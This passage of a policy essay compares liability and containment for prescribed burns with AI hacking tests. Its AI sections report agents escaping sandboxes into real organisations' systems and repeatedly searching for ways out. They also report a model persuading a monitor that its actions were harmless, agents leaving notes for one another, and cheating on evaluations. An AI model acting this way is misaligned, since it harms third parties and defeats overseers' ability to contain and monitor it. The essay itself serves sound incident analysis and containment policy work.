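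Every entry in a shared library would need to cover a minimum set of subjects, and NWCG's five would adapt well: the conditions before the test, whether the test plan met the evaluator's policy, whether staff followed the plan, who approved it and whether they were qualified, and who ran it. Entries should also cover a sixth subject, whether the plan and the policy were good enough. Contributors could leave out attack methods and most commercial secrets, because they could record who knew what, and when they decided to continue, with little of either.

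The Gallinas district shows that having a review on file is not enough. Whoever writes a new plan should have to list earlier escapes at the same site or in the same kind of test and explain in writing what the plan does differently. The person approving the plan should check that explanation. In 2021, the planner would have had to explain why the snow described in the plan would last this time.

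## Who pays and who is held responsible

In the United States, victims' chances of compensation for an escaped burn depend largely on who lit it. Congress has twice passed special laws to pay victims of federal burns, partly because lawsuits against the government so often fail. Private landowners' liability depends on state law, and some states are much stricter than others.

### Why suing the government seldom works

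Nobody can sue the US government unless Congress has allowed it. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows suits over the negligence of federal employees, but it excludes decisions that involve policy judgment. *Fighting Fire with Finance* (Morriss, 2026) notes that this exclusion generally protects the government from suits over federal burns, because the decision to burn is discretionary.

The exclusion does not protect an employee who breaks a specific, mandatory rule. A victim of the Las Dispensas burn could have pointed to the plan's 12 percent humidity limit, and the government could have replied with its own reviewers' finding that the crew followed the plan. Agencies therefore have an awkward incentive to write "consider" instead of "must" in their rules, because a mandatory rule gives victims grounds to sue that a suggestion usually does not.

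Suits over firefighting face similar difficulties. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed a timber company's claim that crews had not done enough to stop an Oregon wildfire (Baumhardt, 2024, *Judge dismisses $33M timber lawsuit against US Forest Service*).

States have their own immunity. After the Lower North Fork burn escaped in March 2012 and killed three people, Colorado's legislature waived the state's immunity for injuries from prescribed fires the state had started since 1 January of that year. But existing caps still limited compensation to $150,000 for one person and $600,000 for everyone harmed in a single incident, unless the legislature voted to pay more. *Legal barriers to effective ecosystem management* (Wonkka, Rogers and Kreuter, 2015) cites a figure of $11.3 million for the fire's property damage. The $600,000 cap would have covered about 5 percent of that.

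Insurers also argued that the public bodies behind the burn had in effect taken private property for public use, which would require compensation. A Colorado appeals court rejected this argument in 2015, reasoning that the wildfire, unlike the burn, had no public purpose.

### Two compensation laws

Congress passed the Cerro Grande Fire Assistance Act in July 2000, two months after the fire reached Los Alamos. The act gave the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) $455 million for claims and $45 million to administer them. The Hermit's Peak/Calf Canyon Fire Assistance Act of 2022 has the same basic design. Under both acts, claimants have to show that the fire caused their loss but don't have to prove that anyone was negligent. In return, those who accept a final payment give up their right to sue the government over the same losses.

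The 2022 law began with $2.5 billion, and Congress added money in December 2022 and December 2024, according to PolicyRisk's *Hermit's Peak/Calf Canyon Fire Assistance Act* (2026). The total is now $5.45 billion. By 23 June 2026, a little more than four years after the fire, FEMA had paid more than $3.51 billion, or 64 percent of the total, on about 24,500 claims. The average was roughly $143,000 per claim.

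FEMA describes this as fast, but many claimants disagree and have evidence. The law gives FEMA 180 days to decide a claim, and FEMA officials admit that they sometimes missed the deadline, according to On Land's *Failing to Deliver*. FEMA's inspector general also found that the claims office had not made the legally required reports to Congress. In a letter published by Capitol Releases, members of Congress complained that FEMA had missed its own deadline of 31 March 2025 for paying families who had lost everything.

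By the first half of 2025, claimants had sued FEMA nearly 40 times over payouts, Legal Newsline reported. The claims office had earlier settled seven lawsuits over issues including late decisions and alleged pressure on claimants to drop their lawyers. Neither side admitted wrongdoing, according to The Durango Herald.

The largest dispute is over non-financial losses, such as distress and months away from home. FEMA refused to pay for these, and victims sued in October 2023. Judge James Browning ruled in December 2024 that FEMA had to pay, and he ruled the same way in July 2025, according to KANW's *A judge reaffirms FEMA must pay NM fire victims for emotional damages* (2025). Browning reasoned that New Mexico law covers such losses and that Congress had accepted liability for them in the 2022 law, the Albuquerque Journal reported. A lawyer for some victims had put the amount at $400 million,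 according to the journalist Patrick Lohmann.

FEMA appealed, and the case was still in court in September 2026. Colón (2026), in *Not every loss from the Hermit’s Peak Fire fits on a receipt*, objects that the government caused the disaster and then had another federal agency decide what the government owed. Colón's law firm represents thousands of the victims, so it has a stake in the outcome, but the objection is sound because victims needed a court to correct FEMA's reading of the law and were still waiting for the money almost two years after they first won.

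Some costs are still growing. Rain runs off burned slopes and floods the valleys below, and the National Guard was still helping communities deal with the flooding in 2026. That September, New Mexico sued FEMA for more than $61 million towards the Guard's work (Jones, 2026, *New Mexico wants FEMA to pay for years of wildfire recovery costs*). FEMA had given individual claimants until 3 August to ask it to reopen their claims.

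Despite the delays, victims have received far more under these laws than most could have won in court. The laws' main weakness is that Congress has to pass a new one for each disaster, and someone who loses a barn to a small escape from a federal burn can't expect it to do that.

### Three standards for people who burn

States hold private burners to one of three standards, which CSG West's *Prescribed burning Overview* (2026) summarises for legislators. Under strict liability, burners pay for all the damage their fire does, however careful they were. Under simple negligence, they pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. Under gross negligence, they pay only if they were reckless or extremely careless.

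Suppose a rancher's burn escapes and destroys a neighbour's $200,000 barn. Who bears the loss depends on the standard and on what the rancher did:

| Standard | A freak gust, with no mistakes by the rancher | One side of the fire left unwatched for an hour | The fire left unattended during a red flag warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Rancher | Rancher | Rancher |
| Simple negligence | Neighbour | Probably the rancher | Rancher |
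| Gross negligence | Neighbour | Probably the neighbour | Probably the rancher |

Simple negligence is the usual rule, and it leaves burners unsure whether they would be held liable, because a jury often decides what was reasonable. In a Nebraska case, the burner had a plan, a firebreak, people with tools and the fire chief's permission, but had not followed every part of the plan. The state's Supreme Court held that reasonable people could disagree about whether this was negligent and left the question to a jury.

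Gross negligence is much harder to prove. In one Georgia case, the burner misunderstood how humidity affects fire, and the burn escaped on what the appeals court assumed was a day of high fire danger. The court still found no gross negligence, because the burner had cut firebreaks, had enough people nearby and had checked the wind. By that standard, few of the mistakes at Las Dispensas would have made a private burner liable.

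Florida gives certified burners further protection while a burn is still smouldering, which is when patrols matter most. If the burn later starts a wildfire, that alone is not evidence of gross negligence.

It is hard to say which states apply strict liability. Morriss compared three published lists, and only Oklahoma appears on more than one of them. The lists differ partly because some researchers treated criminal penalties for escaped fires as if they determined who had to pay for the damage.

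### Does lighter liability lead to more burning?

Landowners often say that fear of a lawsuit stops them from burning. Wonkka and colleagues tested this by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders in the south-east. Such counties have similar weather and vegetation but different laws. They used burn permits from 2008 to 2013 to estimate how much private forest, range and pasture people burned.

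Counties with a gross negligence standard burned an average of 7.6 percent of this land a year, compared with 4.1 percent in counties with a simple negligence standard. After adjusting for income, education and population density, the researchers estimated the difference at 9.72 percent. That is hard to reconcile with the much larger gap between the raw averages, so the size of the effect is less clear than its direction.

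A permit also doesn't prove that anyone lit a fire. Only two of the five states, Florida and Georgia, had the gross negligence standard, and both have other reasons to burn a lot, including a long tradition of it. The gap shrank from 4.9 percentage points in 2008 to 2.1 in 2013, which the researchers attribute to drought. The study makes it likely that lighter liability encourages burning, but two states are too few to be sure.

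More burning could also mean more escapes. Wonkka and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Jonathan Yoder, who found more escapes in states with a gross negligence standard but no higher costs from damage and firefighting. Yoder did not know how many burns each state had, so those states may have had more escapes only because they burned more.

The most useful finding for lawmakers may be that requirements such as a written plan or a certified manager made no detectable difference to how much people burned. A state could therefore require more care in return for lighter liability without necessarily reducing burning. Texas A&M AgriLife's *Legal barriers to prescribed burning* (2023) argues that gross negligence laws already work this way, because burners have to follow the requirements to get the protection.

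Voters may not accept the trade after a disaster. In 2012, Tennessee's House passed a bill that set a gross negligence standard, with one vote against. Days before the Senate hearing, the Lower North Fork Fire was front-page news. Opponents argued that the bill would leave burners unaccountable, and its supporters settled for simple negligence.

### Certification, insurance and claims funds

Texas requires a certified burn manager to carry at least $1 million of insurance per incident and $2 million in total. A landowner who puts such a manager in charge is not liable for the damage, and the manager's liability is limited to the required insurance amount, except for gross negligence or intentional harm. A neighbour who loses $3 million could therefore go uncompensated for most of it.

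The arrangement also depends on insurers being willing to sell cover. In some western states, burners have faced premiums of $100,000 a year for $1 million of cover, about ten times what a contractor might once have paid. Some insurers will cover a rancher who burns occasionally but refuse a business that burns full time, which favours people with less practice.

California responded in 2022 by setting aside $20 million for a public fund to cover losses from burns by private groups and tribes, up to $2 million per burn. A state-certified burn boss or an experienced cultural burner has to be in charge. Ten losses at the limit would empty the fund, and Congress set aside more than 270 times as much for Hermits Peak and Calf Canyon. A fund of this size suits ordinary escapes but would be of little use after a catastrophe.

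Morriss would rather have burners own their insurer jointly. They would keep any money left after paying claims, which would give them a reason to share data on escapes and press careless members to improve.

### The arrest in Oregon

In October 2022 Rick Snodgrass, a Forest Service burn boss, led a 300-acre burn on the Malheur National Forest in Oregon. Unexpected winds carried the fire onto a ranch, where it burned about 20 acres. Snodgrass called the police for help, according to an NPR report carried by WFDD. The county sheriff arrested him for reckless burning.

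A grand jury indicted Snodgrass on a misdemeanour charge in February 2024. The defence moved the case to federal court and argued that a federal employee doing federal work was immune from state prosecution (E&E News, *Forest Service ‘burn boss’ case dismissed*). The state did not oppose the request for dismissal, and a judge dismissed the charge on 5 June 2024 (Blue Mountain Eagle, *Reckless burning charge against federal burn boss dismissed*, 2024).

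No court decided whether the burn was reckless, and the argument that ended the case would not help a private burner. Government Executive (2024) reported that the arrest had already caused panic among federal staff. The arrest was a poor way to hold anyone responsible because it put the risk on the person who ran the burn, while those who approved the plan and set the targets faced none. It also gave every other burn boss a reason to say less to a learning review.

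### What Hugging Face received

No compensation law covered the organisations whose systems AI agents entered in 2026. Hugging Face had to trace the intrusion, rebuild the compromised machines and replace credentials. Commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack logs, which contained live attack code, so its staff used a Chinese open-weight model on their own hardware to reconstruct about 17,600 events, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

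According to the same account, OpenAI offered in return its cooperation and a place in its trusted access programme for cyber defence. The account mentions no payment or lawsuit, but it dates from soon after the incident, and companies often settle such matters in private. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible.

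### Computer-misuse law and intent

Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, a person commits a hacking offence only by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or intentionally damaging one. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, which would apply to AISI's staff, likewise requires intent to gain access and knowledge that the access is unauthorised.

Courts look for intent in people and companies, and nobody at OpenAI chose to enter Hugging Face's systems. Telling a model to attack a fictional target is different from meaning it to attack a real one, though a prosecutor could point out that the company told its models to hack and removed their safeguards. Prosecution would become more plausible if staff learned that an agent was inside someone else's system and let it continue.

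Fire law handles a deliberate act with an accidental result better than American hacking law, which has no offence of causing an intrusion through carelessness. In a 1997 North Carolina case, a man charged with negligently causing a forest fire argued that he hadn't been negligent because he had lit his prescribed burn on purpose. The court answered that he had set the first fire deliberately and caused the second by leaving a stump smouldering. An escaped AI test similarly involves a deliberate test and an accidental intrusion.

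The act also lets victims sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. They still have to show a violation of the act, and it rules out suits over negligently designed software. Most victims of a test escape would therefore do better with an ordinary negligence claim.

### Negligence, contracts and insurance

To win a negligence claim, the victim has to show that the evaluator owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a loss. In 2026, Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access when they did, and OpenAI ran its tests without the monitors that read the models' reasoning. Both facts would help to show a lack of care.

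An evaluator might answer that its settings were common practice, as AISI did about open internet access. Common practice is relevant but not decisive. In 1932 a US appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios, on which the crews would have heard a warning. Few tugs carried radios then, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

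The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle. Many US states limit negligence claims for purely financial harm, where nobody is injured and no property is damaged. The limit doesn't apply to a burned barn, which is property damage, but it may apply to the cost of investigating an intrusion.

A contract between a developer and an outside evaluator can settle who checks the network, who notifies victims and who reimburses whom, but it can't take away a third party's right to sue either company. Some landowners' burn associations have a useful model. In Washington's Mt. Adams association, the landowner who hosts a burn agrees to cover third parties' claims against the volunteers, unless a volunteer was grossly negligent. A developer could make the same promise to a small evaluator that couldn't afford to pay for the damage from a large intrusion.

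Insurance may not cover the damage from an escaped burn or AI test. Insurers began to exclude wildfires from many general liability policies after heavy losses. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding harm from generative AI. An evaluator should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers its own agent breaking into someone else's system.

### Duties to report

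Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Most of the law's definition covers incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic harm, and none of the test escapes is known to have caused any of these.

One part of the law could still apply. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. A hacking test is not designed to make a model deceive its developer, so an escape during one might count. However, a developer could argue that agents that broke through a barrier had not deceived anyone. The duty also falls on developers, so it wouldn't apply to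 a contractor such as Irregular unless the contractor also trained such models.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The accompanying code of practice gives signatories five days to make an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach. But the act generally excludes testing done before a model goes on the market, unless it takes place in real-world conditions. Regulators would have to decide whether a test that escapes its sandbox counts as real-world testing.

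Both laws are mainly about informing governments. But a company whose systems an agent has entered needs to know sooner than a regulator does, because it has to replace its passwords. Data-protection laws don't solve this, since they generally require the organisation that held the data to notify the people affected, and it can't do that if it hasn't noticed the intrusion.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

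Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House on 23 July 2026, citing the Hugging Face intrusion as an example of the danger. The sponsor's draft would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models and to report a "covered incident" to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 15 days. Breaking these rules could cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day.

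The draft bill counts an incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". On a plain reading, it could therefore exclude the incident its sponsors cited. This is probably because the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in.

The wording is open to argument. The draft defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", and an agent on a stranger's server is no longer in one. But the draft does not define "other structured testing", and a developer's lawyers would surely argue that this phrase covers the agent's conduct. Congress could fix this by exempting only conduct that stays within a test's environment and scope.

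Digital Policy Alert's *AI Kill Switch Act including performance monitoring requirement* (2026) listed the bill as under deliberation from the day it was introduced. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reported that in late June Moran had also introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require developers to report safety incidents.

### Should evaluators pay regardless of fault?

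*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* ends with the view that "whoever removes known safety measures owns what happens next". As a legal rule, that would be close to strict liability.

The economic case for strict liability comes from Steven Shavell, whose 1980 analysis Morriss applies to burning. Under a negligence rule, people take enough care to avoid blame but have no reason to consider doing the dangerous thing less often. Strict liability makes them consider both. Shavell thought it suited activities that are unusual and clearly risky, when the victims are going about their normal lives. Dangerous capability tests fit that description well. Strict liability would also spare victims from having to prove carelessness when most of the evidence is inside the company that ran the test.

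The main objection to strict liability is that tests have public benefits that the evaluator doesn't collect. Suppose a test is worth $60,000 to the evaluator and $100,000 to everyone else, and that even with reasonable care it has a 1 in 100 chance of doing $10 million of damage. The expected damage is $100,000, which is less than the total benefit of $160,000, so the test should go ahead. Under strict liability the evaluator would cancel it, because it would expect to pay more in damages than the test is worth to it. If the public benefit were only $20,000, the test would not be worth its risk, but under a negligence rule the evaluator would run it anyway, because it wouldn't have to pay for the damage if it had taken reasonable care.

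States chose lighter liability for burning largely because of this public benefit. That reason for lighter liability is weaker for a large AI developer, which needs the test results to release a product that may earn billions. Under heavier liability, it would probably keep testing and spend more on containment. The case for lighter liability is stronger for universities, non-profit groups and small firms, which may test models for the public's benefit and could not survive one large claim.

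Strict liability could also discourage disclosure. Suppose an intrusion cost its victim $1 million and there is a 1 in 5 chance that anyone will trace it to the developer. The developer would pay $1 million if it disclosed the intrusion, but $200,000 on average if it stayed silent. For silence to cost more on average, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed $4 million on top of the compensation. The problem is realistic, because the first two companies Anthropic contacted had not noticed its models' intrusions.

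On the other hand, negligence law discourages a developer's staff from admitting mistakes in a review, because payment depends on fault and anything they admit may become evidence for the victim. If the developer has to pay regardless of fault, its staff can explain their mistakes with less at stake.

On balance, developers should pay the direct costs of a test escape, including investigation, repairs and lost data, whether or not they were careless. Payments should be capped at a level insurers can price, but the cap should not apply if the developer was grossly negligent or hid the intrusion. When a contractor ran the test, the victim should be able to claim from the developer, which can then recover the money from the contractor under their contract. Small evaluators working in the public interest would need a fund like California's, with the developers whose models they test paying into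 it.

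## How far the comparison with fire holds

USDA said in 2022 that 99.84 percent of Forest Service burns go according to plan, which implies about seven escapes a year. The Government Accountability Office went through the escapes one by one, and its report *Fully Following Leading Practices for Agency Reforms Would Strengthen Prescribed Fire Program* (2024) lists 43 in almost 50,000 burns between 2012 and 2021. That is 0.09 percent, or between four and five a year. Only two years had seven or more, 2018 with eight and 2021 with nine.

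Part of the gap may come from what each agency counted. GAO included only burns that somebody declared wildfires, and a burn can depart from its plan without a declaration. A declaration also doesn't always mean the crew lost control. The list includes the 2018 Gallinas pile burn, where the district was worried about ash in the city's water.

On either figure, escapes are rare. The two AI figures are much further apart:

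| Source | Escapes | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| USDA | About 7 a year | About 4,500 burns a year | 0.16% |
| GAO | 43 | Almost 50,000 burns | 0.09% |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 6 | 141,006 runs | 0.004% |
| AISI | 10 | 122 runs | 8.2% |

The table doesn't show how dangerous these activities are relative to each other, even though ranking them by its figures would make Anthropic's tests about 20 times safer than burning a forest and AISI's nearly 100 times more dangerous.

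### Why nobody should rank these rates

In July, Anthropic counted a run only if the model got into a real organisation's systems. AISI instead counted any action against real people or organisations outside the test's limits, including failed attempts.

Anthropic and AISI also used different denominators. Anthropic's 141,006 runs were those in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, though it intends most of its hacking tests to run offline. All 122 of AISI's runs had open access. By September, Anthropic had found a seventh run and searched 481 million transcripts, which gives a rate of about one in 69 million. That rate is thousands of times lower than July's because Anthropic had added a huge number of transcripts in which an escape was never likely, not because the tests had become that much safer.

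The models and tasks matter just as much. Claude Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21 percent of its runs at AISI, and took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, it never attacked. Anthropic warns that the 82 percent is probably too high, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Even so, an evaluator can't apply a model's escape rate from one test to the next.

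Small samples can also miss a real risk of escape. The five other models tested at AISI had no escapes in their 44 runs, but models that escaped once in every 20 runs on average would still get through 44 runs without an escape about one time in ten.

Even that calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose an evaluator runs tests in batches of 10,000, and each run has its own 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping. A batch will average one escape, and ten or more will happen about once in nine million batches. Suppose instead that one batch in 100 has a faulty connection, and that 1 percent of the runs in that batch escape. The average is still one escape per batch, but one batch has about 100 escapes and the other 99 have none. More often than not, the evaluator would see no escapes in its first 50 batches and conclude that its tests were extremely safe.

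Anthropic's seven runs look more like the faulty batch, since they shared one partner's misconfiguration and four were attempts at the same test. Agents can also influence one another during a test, so the 700 agents that Greenblatt (2026) found in the attack on Hugging Face could count as 700 escapes or as one.

### One very large loss

Even a reliable escape rate would be a poor guide to damage. The median escape on GAO's list burned 68 acres outside its planned boundary, and all 43 together burned about 89,600. The two escapes that merged in New Mexico in 2022 burned more than 341,000 acres, about 5,000 times the median.

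Adding those two burns to the ten-year figures raises the area lost per burn from 1.8 acres to 8.6, but raises the escape rate only from 0.086 to 0.090 percent. The escape rate alone therefore barely reflects the worst fire in the state's history.

Acres are a crude measure of harm. The largest escape on the list burned 20,881 acres in North Carolina and damaged only natural resources, while a 715-acre escape in California damaged buildings. The average loss from the AI incidents of 2026 is also a poor guide to how much damage the worst test escape could do, because nobody has reported one with damage on the scale of the New Mexico fire.

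### Fire does not look for a way out

A weak spot in a control line may never matter if wind and slope push the fire against other parts of the line, but an AI agent may try one route after another. AISI wrote that its agent "kept searching for a way through", and Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*.

The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 did this even after trying to abort its task. According to Anthropic, it had accidentally made its own target unreachable, and a fault in the test software kept it running through seven more attempts to give up.

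Suppose a barrier has 100 places where something could cross, and one of them is weak. A fire that reaches five places at random has a 5 percent chance of finding the weak one. An agent that tries all 100 will find it. A second line of defence is therefore even more important for AI tests than for prescribed burns. But a barrier's past success is almost no evidence that it will hold in an AI test. If a sandbox has contained 1,000 runs, the agents in those runs may all have been able to solve their task and had no reason to look for a way out.

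Fire has no counterpart to training, which partly determines how readily an agent breaks the rules. The Decoder reported that AISI found cheating rates of 7.8 to 14.1 percent in its cyber evaluations, with no clear link to how capable the model was. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was blocked. It released the other version, which its employees found much more usable, and is now reasonably confident that leaving out those exercises was a mistake.

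A developer may be able to make a model less inclined to escape, which a burn boss can't do with a fire. Evaluators shouldn't rely on that yet. Claude Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox in one set of Anthropic's simulations, but it took a severely harmful action in 33 percent of runs in another.

### Measuring the danger first

A burn boss can measure the humidity before lighting anything, but an evaluator runs the test to find out how capable the model is. The lesson of the burn prescription is therefore weaker for AI, because the most important condition is unknown until the test is over.

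Burn crews and evaluators differ less than they seem to in how well they can judge risk beforehand. The crew at Las Dispensas measured humidity but apparently got it wrong. Evaluators can draw on the results of earlier models and start with tests on a closed network, though they often have little time to do so. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the typical turnaround for its tests at about 48 to 72 hours.

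### Halting a run

An evaluator can end a run by shutting down a machine, but a burn crew has no equivalent way to stop a fire. This difference weakens the lesson about travel times, since an evaluator's reserves don't have to travel to the site. It also removes the best reason for flexible trigger points, because halting a run leaves no unburned fuel beside a control line and usually loses only the test result. Triggers for AI tests can therefore be stricter than NWCG's.

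All this depends on someone noticing, which took days in the July incidents, and on the agent not having already done damage elsewhere. The lesson about lookouts matters even more for AI than for fire, because a monitor may read an agent's argument that its actions are harmless. In the incident with the malicious package, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, compared with about 50 percent when researchers hid the reasoning.

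### Open air and closed networks

In USDA's 2022 review, Randy Moore wrote that the Forest Service "can never guarantee that prescribed fires won't escape". He called this a trade-off, since the alternative is more large wildfires. That is a fair defence of burning, because every burn takes place outdoors.

An evaluator can often run a test on a network with no outside connections. The argument that some risk to outsiders is unavoidable does not apply to such a test. The remaining risks are that the network is not really closed, as in Anthropic's tests, or that an agent breaks out, as in OpenAI's. It is harder to say how many tests an evaluator can run this way without spoiling the results.

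### Do realistic tests need the internet?

The incidents of 2026 have led some specialists to call for more internet access in tests. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that technology firms have isolated their sandboxes for a generation so that malware and other software under test can't harm anyone outside. The Next Web's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) reports that security firms now argue that measuring what a model can do requires realistic conditions. Irregular concedes that controlled internet access may let models get past containment, but calls it "at times critical" for realism.

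The reasoning behind this is sound. A real attacker looks up the target, downloads tools and rents servers. A model that can't do these things in a test may fail a task it would complete in the real world, and a developer that trusts the low score may release the model with too little protection. Irregular sells such tests and was answering for its own incidents, so it has an interest in making this argument. But AISI, which doesn't sell tests, gave much the same reason for its open access.

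One reply is that internet access can also make a score too high. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built a tool to search its old transcripts for cheating. In Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, it found three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had used a solution from the internet, and one in which OpenAI's o3 had. These four instances don't refute the case for internet access, since an evaluator can discard those results or write new exercises, but they do show that a connected test isn't automatically more accurate.

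The Mythos 5 incident also suggests that connecting a test to the real internet doesn't guarantee that the model will believe the stakes are real. The model had access to the real internet but argued that it was in a simulation. A capability test may still be valid in that case, because the model still has to make the attack work. But an evaluator who wants to know how a model behaves when it believes the stakes are real may not find out.

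Evaluators can settle much of the dispute by asking what the agent needs the connection for. AISI's agents needed to download tools, which an evaluator can copy into the sandbox beforehand. An agent that has to research a target can use saved web pages. The remaining tests require an agent to deal with live services or strangers. Simulation is least convincing for these tests, but they also put people at risk who never agreed to take part.

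For those tests, evaluators should accept a less accurate score. A developer can allow for the error by assuming the model is somewhat more capable than it appeared and choosing safeguards to match. Some models will then get stronger filters than they need, which will hinder legitimate users, but the developer can relax a filter later.

An evaluator that allows internet access can still limit it to certain destinations, and Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had not done so. OpenAI has promised to review how it assesses outside evaluators' requests for internet access.

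### More than a century of fire

American agencies have dealt with wildland fire for more than a century, though they spent much of that time putting fires out. Forest Service officials told GAO that mastering the skills for large burns can take ten years or more. Anthropic began its hacking tests in February 2025, so nobody has ten years' experience with them. The rule that a riskier burn needs a more qualified burn boss applies less well to AI tests, because evaluators don't yet know which qualifications matter.

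Despite its experience, the Forest Service still measures its progress in acres treated and has struggled for years to measure how much it reduces wildfire risk, GAO found. According to agency documents, counting acres may add to the pressure on staff to burn in conditions that make an escape more likely. One national forest now aims never to miss a period of suitable weather, and its officials say they burn more effectively as a result. An AI evaluator whose managers count finished tests could put the same pressure on its staff, so this lesson applies fully to AI testing.

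Evaluators can also catch up by replaying parts of an incident many times, as Anthropic did through resampling. The Forest Service can't burn the same hillside again under the same conditions to see whether the fire would still escape.

### Rocket ranges and high-containment laboratories

A burn plan has a complexity rating, but it doesn't have to state how much harm to the public would be acceptable. US rules for commercial rocket launches limit the expected number of public casualties to 1 in 10,000 per launch, and the risk to any one person to 1 in a million. Engineers calculate expected casualties by multiplying the chance of each failure by the number of people it would hurt, so a rare disaster is weighted by its harm, whereas an escape rate counts it the same as a minor escape.

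Many rockets carry a system, separate from their guidance, that can destroy them if they leave their permitted path. On a traditional range, an officer who doesn't work for the launch company sends the command, while newer systems act automatically. This is a better model than fire for stopping an AI test, because the people who want the result don't decide whether to stop. The numerical limit on risk is harder to apply to AI. Engineers can estimate where debris will fall, which nobody can yet do for the targets an agent will attack.

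Under US biosafety guidance, staff in high-containment laboratories handle a germ at the highest level of containment if it is closely related to one that needs that level, until they have enough data to justify a lower one. Evaluators could likewise assume that a new model is at least as dangerous as its closest relative until they have enough data to show otherwise. These laboratories also filter the air and sterilise the waste that leaves the containment area, without waiting for evidence that it is contaminated.

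The largest gap in the comparison with fire is that a fire can't plan its escape, while an AI might. Rockets and germs can't plan either, so comparisons with them don't fill that gap. Germs have still escaped from laboratories through neglect. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus infected cattle in southern England, and investigators concluded that it had probably leaked from old drains that a research institute shared with a vaccine company.

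## A containment plan for one dangerous capability test

Since August 2026, developers and government agencies have published rules for containing AI tests. They largely agree on the technical measures but have written much less about who makes decisions and how quickly.

### Anthropic's practices for outside evaluators

At the end of August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It follows them in its own tests too. Besides having the model attack its own sandbox first, evaluators should:

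- keep the sandbox off the internet by default, with one outside connection to the service that runs the model, and verify this before every evaluation;
- confirm that each task is solvable in principle;
- state in every prompt which targets, actions and parts of the network are in scope;
- run a live monitor that knows the scope and, if a run breaks it, alerts a person and ends the run.

Anthropic wants evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet," because a statement like "You do not have internet access" becomes false if someone has left a connection open. Preliminary experiments at OpenAI suggest that instructions can have a large effect. When its models ran with the software and standing instructions of Codex, its commercial coding product, their tendency to attack systems outside a hacking test's scope could fall to less than 1 percent of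 its usual level. However, OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together, so the instructions may not explain the whole drop.

"Solvable in principle" is a weak standard because a faulty prompt can still hide the solution, as at AISI, or the task can break during a run, as in Anthropic's January incident. Anthropic also doesn't set response times or specify who may approve a restart and who contacts the victims.

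### The AI Security Institute's changes

After its incident, AISI promised changes to internet access, live monitoring and test design. It had made all three by 1 October, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Its test designers should now assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and limit in advance how far it could get.

AISI already had guidelines for choosing a sandbox, which *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* introduced in August 2025. They classify isolation by the tools an agent can use, how well the sandbox protects the machine it runs on, and what the agent can reach over the network. A senior manager and a technical lead then decide what each test needs. In the July test, AISI protected its own machines but left the network open. Separate ratings make such a gap easy to see, but the manager and the lead still have to judge how much network access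 is too much for a particular model.

The toolkit improves on one aspect of Anthropic's default by keeping the software that runs the test outside the sandbox. That software sends commands in, so the agent's machine needs no connection to the model. AISI acknowledges that an agent might one day try to attack the software from inside the sandbox.

### Guidance from governments and industry

The US agencies responsible for technical standards, signals intelligence and civilian cyber defence published joint guidance in October. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests and noted that it is voluntary.

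NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten practices, from preparation to public reporting. The agencies advise evaluators to restrict communication between agents and, where possible, to discard infrastructure after one use and allow network connections only to listed addresses. They also tell evaluators to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often.

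The agencies also define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant action that nobody instructed and that compromises the operator's limits or oversight, whether or not it affects anyone outside. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another in May would probably have counted as at least a near-miss, which would have given the team that saw them a formal reason to report them. The agencies want evaluators to score incidents by severity but list severity scores as future work.

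The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise these tests. The directorate recommends using short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly and rehearsing the emergency shutdown. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The paper's list of key actions gives no time limit for the shutdown.

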